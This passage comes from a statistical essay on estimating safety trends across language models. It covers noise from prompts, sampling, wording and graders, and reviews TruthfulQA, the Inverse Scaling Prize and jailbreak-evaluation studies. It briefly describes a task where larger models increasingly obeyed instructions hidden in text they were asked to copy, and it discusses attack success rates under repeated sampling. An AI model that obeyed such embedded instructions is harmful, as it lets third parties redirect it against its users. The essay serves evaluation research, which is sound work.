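The lower end is impossible, which is one reason not to fit a straight line to rates. The usual alternative is to fit it to the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

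logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit has no upper or lower limit, and any predicted logit converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. The logit scale also better reflects relative changes in low failure rates. A fall from 2% to 1% halves the number of failures, while a fall from 18% to 17% hardly changes it. The two falls are the same size when measured in rates, but the first is much larger when measured in logits.

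In the logit fit, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of failure by about 0.95. The predicted failure rate for the new model is 5.2%, with an interval from 2.0% to 12.7%. The straight line and the logit curve each account for about 86% of the variation among the five models, but one predicts almost twice as many failures for the new model as the other. Five models are too few to tell which shape is right, and the choice matters most for predictions beyond the range of the data.

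The logit is undefined for a model that never fails, because calculating it would require the logarithm of zero. Logistic regression avoids this problem by fitting the curve to the counts of failures. But standard logistic regression treats every response as independent, so the evaluator has to add a term for differences between models, or the p-value will again be misleadingly small.

### Choices made after seeing the data

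These calculations assume that the evaluator chose the models and the score in advance. With few models, later choices can change the result considerably. In the five-model example, the slope is −0.2 from A to C and −0.8 from C to E. An evaluator could honestly report either as the trend over three consecutive models. Leaving out C because it looks unusual keeps the slope at −0.52 but lowers p from 0.024 to 0.01.

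Evaluators also choose the end point. An evaluator might test for a trend after the fourth, fifth and sixth releases and announce one as soon as p falls below 0.05. Testing three times raises the overall false-alarm rate above 5%, though not above 15%.

Safety evaluations usually produce many scores, and each one is another chance to find a trend by luck. If none of the scores is related to capability, an evaluator who tests five independent scores at the 5% level has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant trend, and one who tests ten has a 40% chance. Scores from the same models are usually correlated, which lowers these chances but rarely brings them back to 5%. Gelman and Carlin recommend checking a design after the results are in as well as before, partly because researchers can analyse data in many ways and could not have planned all of them.

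Selecting test questions can have the same effect. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, making up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. The gap on these problems is 1.34 standard deviations, which is very large. But the problems were selected because larger models did worse on them. If the same responses were used to select the problems and measure the gap, some of the gap is guaranteed. The paper also checks the pattern within four model families, which had 11, five, three and two sizes. The family with two sizes adds little, because one of the two has to do worse unless they tie.

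### TruthfulQA

Trends extrapolated from older language models can be tested against published results for the larger models that followed. The best-known case concerns truthfulness. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They expected larger models to imitate human text more closely and so repeat more of its errors. Their main comparison covered four sizes each of GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J and UnifiedQA and two of GPT-2, for a total of 14 models. In all four families, the largest model was less truthful than the smallest.

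GPT-3 had the most regular trend:

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True answers | Answers both true and informative | Truth score on questions not screened on GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 0.378 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 0.316 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 0.258 |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 0.284 |

The share of true answers fell by about 6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The correlation with the logarithm of size is −0.94, but with only four models the p-value is 0.06. For a model five times as large as the biggest GPT-3, the fitted line predicts 14% true answers, with a 95% prediction interval from below zero to 36%. That interval includes almost every score between zero and the smallest model's.

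The other two columns show how much the trend depends on how answers were scored and questions were selected. Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as true, and the smaller models gave more uninformative answers. When answers must be both true and informative, the largest model did better than the smallest in every family. Lin and colleagues also tested draft questions on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which lowered that model's score especially. On the 380 questions they wrote without this screening, the largest GPT-3 did slightly better than the second largest, and the correlation is −0.71, with a p-value of 0.29.

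Lin and colleagues had better evidence than the slope. When they changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so size wasn't making the models worse at answering questions in general. The GPT-Neo/J models also became less truthful with size, although nobody had screened the questions on them. The finding was a sound description of the models tested. Lin and colleagues also forecast cautiously that making GPT-3 or GPT-J five times larger was unlikely to improve the scores dramatically, while larger models trained or prompted for truthfulness might do much better. A prompt alone raised the largest GPT-3's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, a bigger change than the whole trend across sizes.

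The trend did not last. Later the same year, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose with size in DeepMind's Gopher family, whose largest model had 280 billion parameters. The paper notes that the difference may be due to the format, which showed the models the answer options. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that truthfulness rose with capability across 26 chat models. Those models had received training that GPT-3 lacked, so the reversal doesn't show that size alone would have fixed the problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) still cites the original result among findings that suggest misalignment may grow with scale.

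### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. Contestants plotted their results for GPT-3, which came in four sizes. If size made no difference, scores would fall at every step by chance on one task in 24, or about four of the 99. To guard against such chance results, the organisers tested submissions on unreleased models from Anthropic and on DeepMind's models, which contestants couldn't use. Most of the winning trends held in most of the model families, which had between four and nine sizes each.

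Most of the contest's downward trends did not hold in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM, the largest of which used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still got steadily worse with size. Six were U-shaped, with performance falling and then recovering, and one improved throughout. When the researchers added one worked example to the prompt, the remaining four became U-shaped or flat.

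The evidence for the reversals also comes from few models. Four scores in random order form a U one time in four, so about three of 11 tasks would show a U by chance. McKenzie and colleagues question several of the U-shaped labels. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. The recovery was strong on only two, a rounding task and Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome.

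A trend that holds across four models can reverse at the fifth. On the Hindsight Neglect task, accuracy fell at every step across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. On Memo Trap, which asks for a famous quotation with a changed ending, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model, so the decline continued. No one could have told from the earlier scores which trend would reverse.

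Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. When asked what a beagle is not a type of, a small model answers at random, a medium-sized one answers "dog", as if the "not" were missing, and a large enough one answers correctly. Performance therefore falls and then rises as models get larger. A line fitted only to small and medium-sized models can have a narrow interval and still wrongly predict that larger models will do worse, because the interval is calculated as if the relation were linear.

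This record probably overstates how often trends reverse, since the judges chose tasks partly because performance on them fell steadily, and extreme results tend to look less extreme when retested. Most of the models had also received no safety training. But some trends also reversed for the worse. One winning task tested whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in text it was supposed to copy. Performance improved with size among the smallest models, up to about 10²¹ training operations, and then got worse in every family the contest tested. An evaluator with only the smaller models would have forecast that larger ones would resist such attacks better.

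## Noise from prompt choice and repeated sampling

Even if capability and safety were perfectly related, the points on a safety trend would not lie exactly on a line, because an evaluator can only estimate each model's failure rate. In the five-model example, model A failed on 18% of 200 prompts. It would probably have scored differently on 200 other prompts, or if it had answered the same prompts again. Adding prompts reduces both kinds of noise, but collecting more responses to each prompt reduces only the noise from randomness in the model's responses.

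### The variance of a failure rate

Suppose a model's probability of failing depends on the prompt, such as 0% for a request it always refuses and 60% for a borderline one. Across all the prompts the evaluator could have chosen, these probabilities have mean p, the model's true failure rate, and variance B (for "between prompts").

On a prompt with failure probability q, a single response has a variance of q(1 − q), because it either fails or doesn't. Let W (for "within prompts") be the average of this variance over all prompts. If the evaluator averages K independent responses to each prompt, the variance from the responses falls to W/K. The result for a randomly chosen prompt then has variance B from the choice of prompt and W/K from the responses. These add up, and averaging over n independent prompts divides the sum by n:

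variance of the measured failure rate = (B + W/K) / n

Miller sets out the same decomposition. When every response counts as either a failure or a success, B + W equals p(1 − p). With one response per prompt, the formula becomes p(1 − p)/n, which gave model A its standard error of 2.7 percentage points. That figure includes both kinds of noise, but we can't tell from one response per prompt how much comes from each.

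The split between noise from prompt choice and noise from repeated sampling determines whether extra responses are worth collecting. The table shows the standard error for three invented versions of model A, all with a true failure rate of 18%.

| How the failures are spread | 200 prompts, 1 response each | 200 prompts, 5 responses each | 200 prompts, 10 responses each | 1,000 prompts, 1 response each |
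|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on 18% of prompts, never on the rest | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Fails 60% of the time on 30% of prompts, never on the rest | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Fails 18% of the time on every prompt | 2.7 points | 1.2 points | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

An extra response to the same prompt adds nothing if the model always behaves the same way on that prompt, and adds as much as a new prompt if all prompts are equally risky. In the middle row, B and W are almost equal (0.076 and 0.072), so even unlimited responses to the 200 prompts would leave a standard error of 1.9 points, about the same as a single response to each of 400 prompts.

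For a fixed total number of responses, new prompts are therefore at least as good as repeats and usually better. Repeats make sense when prompts take a lot of work to write, as long agent scenarios do, or when the evaluator cares only about these particular prompts. In the second case, B drops out and the variance is W/(nK).

For its audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic nearly doubled the number of scenarios and ran each one twice instead of three times. Under the formula, using sessions for new scenarios rather than repeats lowers the variance of the average score. If B and W were equal, the change would have lowered it by about 41%, with only 28% more sessions.

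Evaluators can also underestimate the standard error if they count every response as an independent data point. For ten responses to each of 200 prompts in the middle row, they would calculate 0.9 points instead of the correct 2.0.

### Variants of the same request

Many benchmarks include the same request in several wordings. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so five versions provide less information than five unrelated requests. The design effect introduced for models from the same developer also applies here, with m as the number of versions per request. If the 200 prompts are 40 requests in five versions each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. Model A's standard error would then rise from 2.7 to 4.7 points, about the same as with 67 unrelated prompts.

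Clustered standard errors account for the tendency of scores in the same group to be above or below average together. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on capability tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and scored a small model on each set. When each problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When each set had ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide, so the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

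Clustering adds less noise when the members of a group differ from one another. Qiu found that drawing 40 coding tasks from two software repositories, instead of at random, raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Neither test measures safety, but variants of one harmful request are probably closer to the maths templates than to the coding tasks.

The correction needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates to estimate the uncertainty, the intervals from ten templates still contained the true score only 85% of the time. A handful of base requests is too few to estimate how much a benchmark's results would change with other requests, however many variants it includes.

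### Comparing models on the same prompts

Testing two models on the same prompts cancels some of the noise in the comparison. If the set has more hard prompts than usual, both failure rates rise, and the difference between them changes less than the rates themselves. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much their results rise and fall together across prompts.

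Models A and E had failure rates of 18% and 8%, and the standard error of the difference was 3.3 points when calculated as if they had faced separate sets of prompts. If both models failed on 12 of the 200 prompts, A alone failed on 24 and E alone failed on four, their results would have a correlation of 0.44 across prompts, and the standard error would fall to 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference would narrow from 3.5–16.5 points to 5–15 points.

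Pairing halves the variance of the difference between two models' scores if the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. In one worked example, Miller puts the reduction at a third, apparently because of an arithmetic error that also affects the example with 969 questions. With the corrected variance, that test would need about 727 questions.

Pairing makes fairly small differences detectable. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Ai2's open 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The version trained to reason before answering gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary chat version. The paired interval for this difference of 3.7 percentage points excluded zero, even though each model answered each prompt only once.

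Extra responses become more useful after pairing, because pairing removes much of the noise from prompts but none of the randomness in responses. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both sources of noise across many pairs of models and found that the randomness in responses was usually larger. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from the responses. The study used only tests of correctness, so the balance may differ for refusals.

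Using the same prompts for every model helps a fitted slope in the same way, because the slope depends only on differences between models. If a harder set of prompts raised all five failure rates in the example by two points, the line would move up by two points and its slope would stay the same.

### Intervals for small failure rates

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested this approximation on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often.

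The approximation works poorly when failure rates are low. Chance variation around a low rate is lopsided because the measured rate can land further above the true rate than below it. The standard error also depends on the measured rate, so if a model happens to fail less often in testing than its true rate implies, its score looks more precise. If it never fails in testing, the interval has zero width.

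Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the probability distribution obtained by starting with all failure rates from 0% to 100% equally likely and updating on the results. Both intervals contained the true rate close to as often as intended, even in small samples.

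| Method | 95% interval for 16 failures in 200 | 95% interval for 0 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.2% to 11.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 5.0% to 12.6% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 5.0% to 12.6% | 0.0% to 1.8% |

For model E's 16 failures, the normal interval is almost as wide as the others but about 0.8 points lower, so it makes the model look slightly too safe. Ignoring clusters of similar prompts could cause a much larger error. With no failures, the normal interval is useless because its width is zero.

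Bowyer and colleagues chose not to set a number of questions above which the normal approximation is safe, because that number depends on the test. They also found that the approximation gave intervals that were too narrow in small clustered and paired comparisons. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to those comparisons, but a Bayesian model of the groups or pairs did better than the normal approximation.

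### How often refusals change

In a study of refusals, Larsen measured the randomness of responses directly by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for 70,080 responses in total. A request "flipped" at a given temperature if its five responses from a model did not all get the same label. On average across the models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

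Not all of these flips would change a failure rate, because a change from refusal to partial answer also counts as a flip. Across all 20 responses, 24.9% of prompts flipped, but this falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The grader also gave different labels to identical responses. At least nine of the 81 prompts that flipped for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 had five identical responses.

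For Llama 3.1 8B alone, Larsen compared single responses with the majority label from all 20 and found that a single response misclassified about 7.6% of prompts. That matters for labelling individual prompts, but when estimating an average failure rate, a response that disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily an error. If a model fails 30% of the time on a prompt, those failures should count toward the average even though the majority label is "safe".

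When a test is repeated, changes in individual labels partly cancel out in the overall failure rate. Suppose 40 of 200 prompts are borderline, each with a 50% chance of failure on every run. Between two runs, about 20 of them (10% of all prompts) will change label, some from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe. The total number of failures will typically change by only four or five, which moves the failure rate by about 2.2 percentage points.

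Larsen's figures put a rough limit on this noise. Llama 3.1 8B did not fully refuse about 17% of the time, so the total variance, B + W, is about 0.14. W is at most the average share of responses that disagree with the majority, which is 0.076. Randomness in the responses therefore accounts for at most about half of the variance, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Over 876 prompts, this randomness would give the failure rate a standard error of at most 0.9 percentage points.

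All four models are small by current standards, and the evidence on newer and larger ones is less direct:

- *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat to rate a pseudoscientific claim 20 times at temperature 0 in each of two test rounds. It refused six times in one round and three times in the other. This shows that a large commercial model can change its decision at that setting, but it concerns only one prompt.
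- In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), Claude models behaved consistently on 87–89% of requests and GPT-5.2 on 75%, but the wording changed as well.
- *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran attacks on an agent using GPT-5.4 three times. The overall success rate was fairly stable, although the counts changed in 14 of 30 categories.
- *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tested agents built on models up to GPT-5.6 Sol, found more vulnerabilities in every model as it added runs.

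The *BLINDSPOT* result needs care because the number of prompts on which a model has failed at least once can only rise with more runs. If a model fails 5% of the time on every prompt, it will fail at least once in ten runs on about 40% of the prompts, though its average failure rate is still 5%. The 40% figure is relevant to a persistent attacker, but an evaluator can't plot it on the same trend line as single-run failure rates.

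A similar problem affects the claim that single responses make models look too safe. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores in a brief test had different failure rates under heavy repeated sampling. The brief test used three responses to each of about 90 prompts, all at temperature 0, while the repeated sampling also used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, so some of the difference may come from temperature. At a fixed temperature, one response per prompt gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average failure rate.

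### Why temperature 0 hides the noise

At temperature 0, a model always picks the word to which it assigns the highest probability. Miller advises against using this setting to remove random variation unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at temperature 0.

In a simplified case, a model either refuses or complies with its first word. At temperature 0, it always makes the choice that is more likely at temperature 1, so a 60% chance of complying with a prompt becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. Rounding each prompt's failure probability this way eliminates W but increases B, because the prompts now differ more.

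Miller's example assumes that the probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature 1, the variance from prompt choice (B) is 1/12 and the variance from repeated sampling (W) is 1/6. At temperature 0, B is 1/4 and W is zero. The total is 1/4 in both cases, so lowering the temperature does not make a score based on one response per prompt more precise. Extra responses per prompt can remove up to two-thirds of the variance at temperature 1, but none at temperature 0. Wang found a similar pattern on a test of code understanding. Total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2.

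Rounding can also change the score. The version of model A that fails 60% of the time on 30% of prompts would always fail on those prompts at temperature 0, so its failure rate would rise from 18% to 30%. If it instead failed 40% of the time on 45% of prompts, the rate would fall from 18% to zero. Real responses involve many word choices, so the effect is rarely this extreme, but a trend measured at temperature 0 may not describe the models as people use them.

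Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical responses either. In Larsen's tests at that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text with all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 17.6%. The differences between responses to the same prompt probably came from small differences in how the hardware rounded its calculations.

### How noise affects the five-model example

The five failure rates in the example have standard errors of 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points, typically about 2.4. Yet the rates deviate from the fitted line by only about 1.9 percentage points. If the errors were independent, sampling noise alone would usually produce more scatter, even if the true failure rates lay exactly on a line.

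The close fit is partly luck. If the models' true rates lay exactly on a line, the measured rates would scatter around it by 1.9 points or less about 42% of the time. But real models differ in their safety training. If those differences typically moved the true rates four points off the line, a fit this close would occur only about one time in 12.

The failure rates have a variance of 19.7 squared percentage points across the five models. The average squared standard error is 5.65, which leaves about 14.05 for real differences between models. The reliability, which is the share of the variance due to real differences, is 14.05 divided by 19.7, or about 0.71.

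Noise in the scores weakens correlations on average, because it adds variation that has nothing to do with capability. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of safety scores × reliability of capability scores)

If the capability scores were exact, the observed correlation would on average be the true correlation multiplied by a factor of about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. A true correlation of −0.8 would appear as about −0.68 on average. An evaluator would need about 42 models instead of 29 for 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.5. If the capability scores had a reliability of 0.9, the factor would fall to 0.80.

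With only five models, chance can easily outweigh this average shrinkage, so the example's true correlation need not be stronger than the observed −0.93. Dividing −0.93 by 0.84 gives −1.10, which is impossible for a correlation. In this sample, the errors happened to strengthen the correlation or weaken it less than usual. Noise in the capability scores also flattens the slope on average, while noise in the failure rates only makes the slope less certain.

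The calculation so far treats the errors as independent, but all five models faced the same prompts. If their results had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, half of the noise variance would be shared and would move all the points together. The noise that affects the fit would then be about 1.7 points per model, slightly less than the observed scatter. The reliability for comparing models would be about 0.86 and the shrinkage factor about 0.93. The real scatter around the line could be only about one point, which would still be suspiciously small for models from different developers.

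Reliability is also hard to estimate from five models. If the errors were independent, uncertainty about the variance between models would by itself allow a reliability anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.97. Reliability also depends on which models the evaluator compares. If the true failure rates were half as spread out and the noise stayed the same, reliability would fall from 0.71 to 0.38, and the shrinkage factor from 0.84 to 0.62. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for trends among frontier models with similar safety records.

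Using 1,000 independent prompts per model instead of 200 would raise the reliability in the example from 0.71 to about 0.93. The calculation includes only noise from prompts and responses. As Messing notes, errors from a fixed choice such as the scoring method don't shrink when an evaluator adds prompts of the same kind.

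## Errors that more prompts do not remove

Running more prompts does not remove errors that come from wording each request in only one way, using one grader, or relying on one capability score per model. These errors can change the slope of the fitted line if they affect some models more than others.

### One wording out of many

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five wordings: the original English, a paraphrase made by machine-translating the English into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical version. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

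| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| Paraphrase | 7.0% | 7.3% | 14.3% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| Chinese | 6.2% | 13.5% | 7.8% | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| Mixed languages | 4.3% | 7.3% | 6.5% | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| Indirect | 6.2% | 8.4% | 7.3% | 10.8% | 6.8% |

GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate in every wording, but the other models changed rank. DeepSeek-V3 was the worst model on the original requests and the second best on the indirect ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the less capable Flash on the original requests, but failed about half as often as Flash in Chinese. An evaluator fitting a safety trend could conclude from the same 370 requests that capability made no difference or that it halved the failure rate.

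Testing with a single wording makes a score less certain, but not necessarily too low. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it underestimates unsafe behaviour, because 5 to 13% of requests that got a safe answer in the original wording got an unsafe one in another. As with repeated runs, that share can only rise as an evaluator adds wordings. But the average failure rate across the five models was lower for the other four wordings (10.5%) than for the original (12.4%).

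Repeating the same prompts doesn't reveal this uncertainty. When the researchers sent the original requests to two of the models five times at temperature 0, none of the 370 safety labels changed for either model. An evaluator who relied on that check would have thought the scores were almost exact.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found similar instability on requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. It tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on five paraphrases of each request. About 25% of the sets of paraphrases got both safe and unsafe answers, and another 21% got only unsafe ones. Random variation between responses may account for some of the mixed sets.

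Wording therefore needs its own term in the variance formula. As before, B is the variance from the choice of prompts, W the variance from repeated sampling, n the number of prompts and K the number of responses to each. If L is the number of wordings and V is the variance of the shift that a wording causes in one model relative to the others, then:

variance of the measured failure rate = (B + W/K) / n + V/L

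More prompts reduce only the sampling noise, not the model-specific shift caused by wording. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, that shift has a standard deviation of roughly three percentage points, after allowing for sampling noise. If the same were true of model A in the five-model example, its standard error with 200 prompts in one wording would be about 4.0 points instead of 2.7. Using 20,000 prompts in one wording would reduce it only to 3.0 points, about the same as dividing 200 prompts among five wordings.

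The three-point figure is a rough guide, because the five wordings are not a random sample of all the ways to ask for something, and three of them came from the same translation tools. An evaluator also has to decide which wordings to include, because those ordinary users choose may give a different trend from those an attacker would try.

The system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, is another fixed choice. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), an automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time across several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as how the software formatted the conversation and how precisely it stored the model's parameters. Without a system prompt, the success rate fell to 47%. If an analyst builds a trend from scores published in different papers, differences in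 setup alone could change a score by 14 percentage points or more.

### How a grader can create a trend

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed failure rate combines the unsafe responses it catches with the safe ones it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

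Suppose every model has a true failure rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 responses from model A, 50 are unsafe, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 catches 45 of them. If its specificity is 0.98, it also flags 19 of the 950 safe responses, so the observed rate is 6.4%. Now suppose later models write longer answers, which give the grader more text to misread, and the grader's specificity falls to 0.93 for model E. It still catches 45 unsafe responses but wrongly flags about 67 safe ones, so the observed rate is about 11%.

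If specificity fell in equal steps from A to E, the expected failure rates would rise in a straight line even though the models' behaviour never changed. More prompts would make this false trend look more convincing. With 2,000 prompts per model, the gap between A and E would be more than five standard errors.

A grader that makes the same errors on every model does less harm. The formula can be rearranged as:

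observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The term in the first brackets is Youden's J, a measure of test quality that is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that grades at random. If sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.98 for every model, J is 0.88, and a true slope of −0.52 would appear as −0.46. Error rates that are the same for every model flatten a trend but can't create one, and they can reverse one only if the grader is worse than chance.

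Real graders' errors do change with the style of the response. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, compared four open safety graders with human labels on 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses. They then had a language model rewrite the responses in other styles. Human labels stayed almost the same, but the graders' error rates did not:

| Grader | Unsafe responses missed: original | Unsafe responses missed: as a story | Safe responses flagged: original | Safe responses flagged: as a story |
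|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

If a model's true failure rate were 5%, the HarmBench classifier's error rates would give an observed rate of about 25% for the original style and 17% for stories. A new model that wrote more often in a narrative style would appear safer with this grader and less safe with Llama Guard 3. These error rates are imprecise because each comes from only 50 responses. The graders would probably also flag fewer safe responses in a test where most safe responses were plain refusals.

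Response length can affect the result in either direction. When Eiras and colleagues added long harmless passages to unsafe responses, the share that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to as much as 94%. With that grader, longer responses could make models look safer, which is the opposite of the effect in the worked example.

Errors also depend on which model wrote the response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on attacks against four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. People labelled only responses that another automatic grader had already flagged, which left out most of the easy cases, so these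 figures do not give general error rates. Adding graders did not reliably fix the errors, because on some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

Other studies suggest further ways for a grader to favour some models:

- Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic phrasing alone could shift graders' preferences between two sources by up to 98%. A developer that trained its models to refuse without apologising could therefore change their scores.
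- *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.
- Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 graders and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies. Writing a clearer definition may therefore not fix a biased grader.

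The wording of the grader's instructions can also change the trend. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses from six models using 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. The gap between these two models was about 10 percentage points with one version and 32 with another, so a line through them could be three times as steep. Using one version for every model keeps the comparison consistent but doesn't show which slope is right. Zhang's study can't show this either, because it had no human labels.

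The order of the models was more stable than the size of the gaps between them. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe in all 12 versions, and most rank changes were among models in the middle. Copyright requests were by far the most sensitive category, with a range of almost 40 points, so leaving them out could make a HarmBench trend less dependent on the grader's instructions.

Some graders do much better. Zhou and colleagues compared their grader's labels with a person's on 185 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.81 for English, Chinese and mixed-language responses separately. A safety trend needs the same kind of check for each model, because a high average could hide a grader that gets worse as models become more capable.

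### When attack success rates are comparable

Some pairs of attack success rates would not be comparable even with a perfect grader. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

Attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same quantity. A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the attack with the higher rate, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. For the other attack, they generated one response to each request. If a single response is harmful 1% of the time, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time, so the number of tries could account for much of the difference.

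The same thing could happen in a safety trend if evaluators attack newer models more persistently than older ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* states more generally that a harm rate depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling procedure as well as the model.

The prompts must also represent the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities asked for something that would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A newer model that stopped refusing harmless requests would appear less safe on such a test.

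A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still bias the comparison between them. In one example, both models have a true attack success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. If its sensitivity is 0.76 and its specificity 0.84 on the first model, but 0.9 and 0.7 on the second, the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The grader understates the first model's rate because its misses outnumber its false alarms, and it overstates the second's because the reverse is true.

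Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which the choice of grader reversed the order of two models. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model grader gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. They recommend that evaluators report a grader's errors separately for each system tested.

### Correcting a grader with human labels

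If people label some of the responses, the evaluator can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity and solve the earlier formula for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to 1978:

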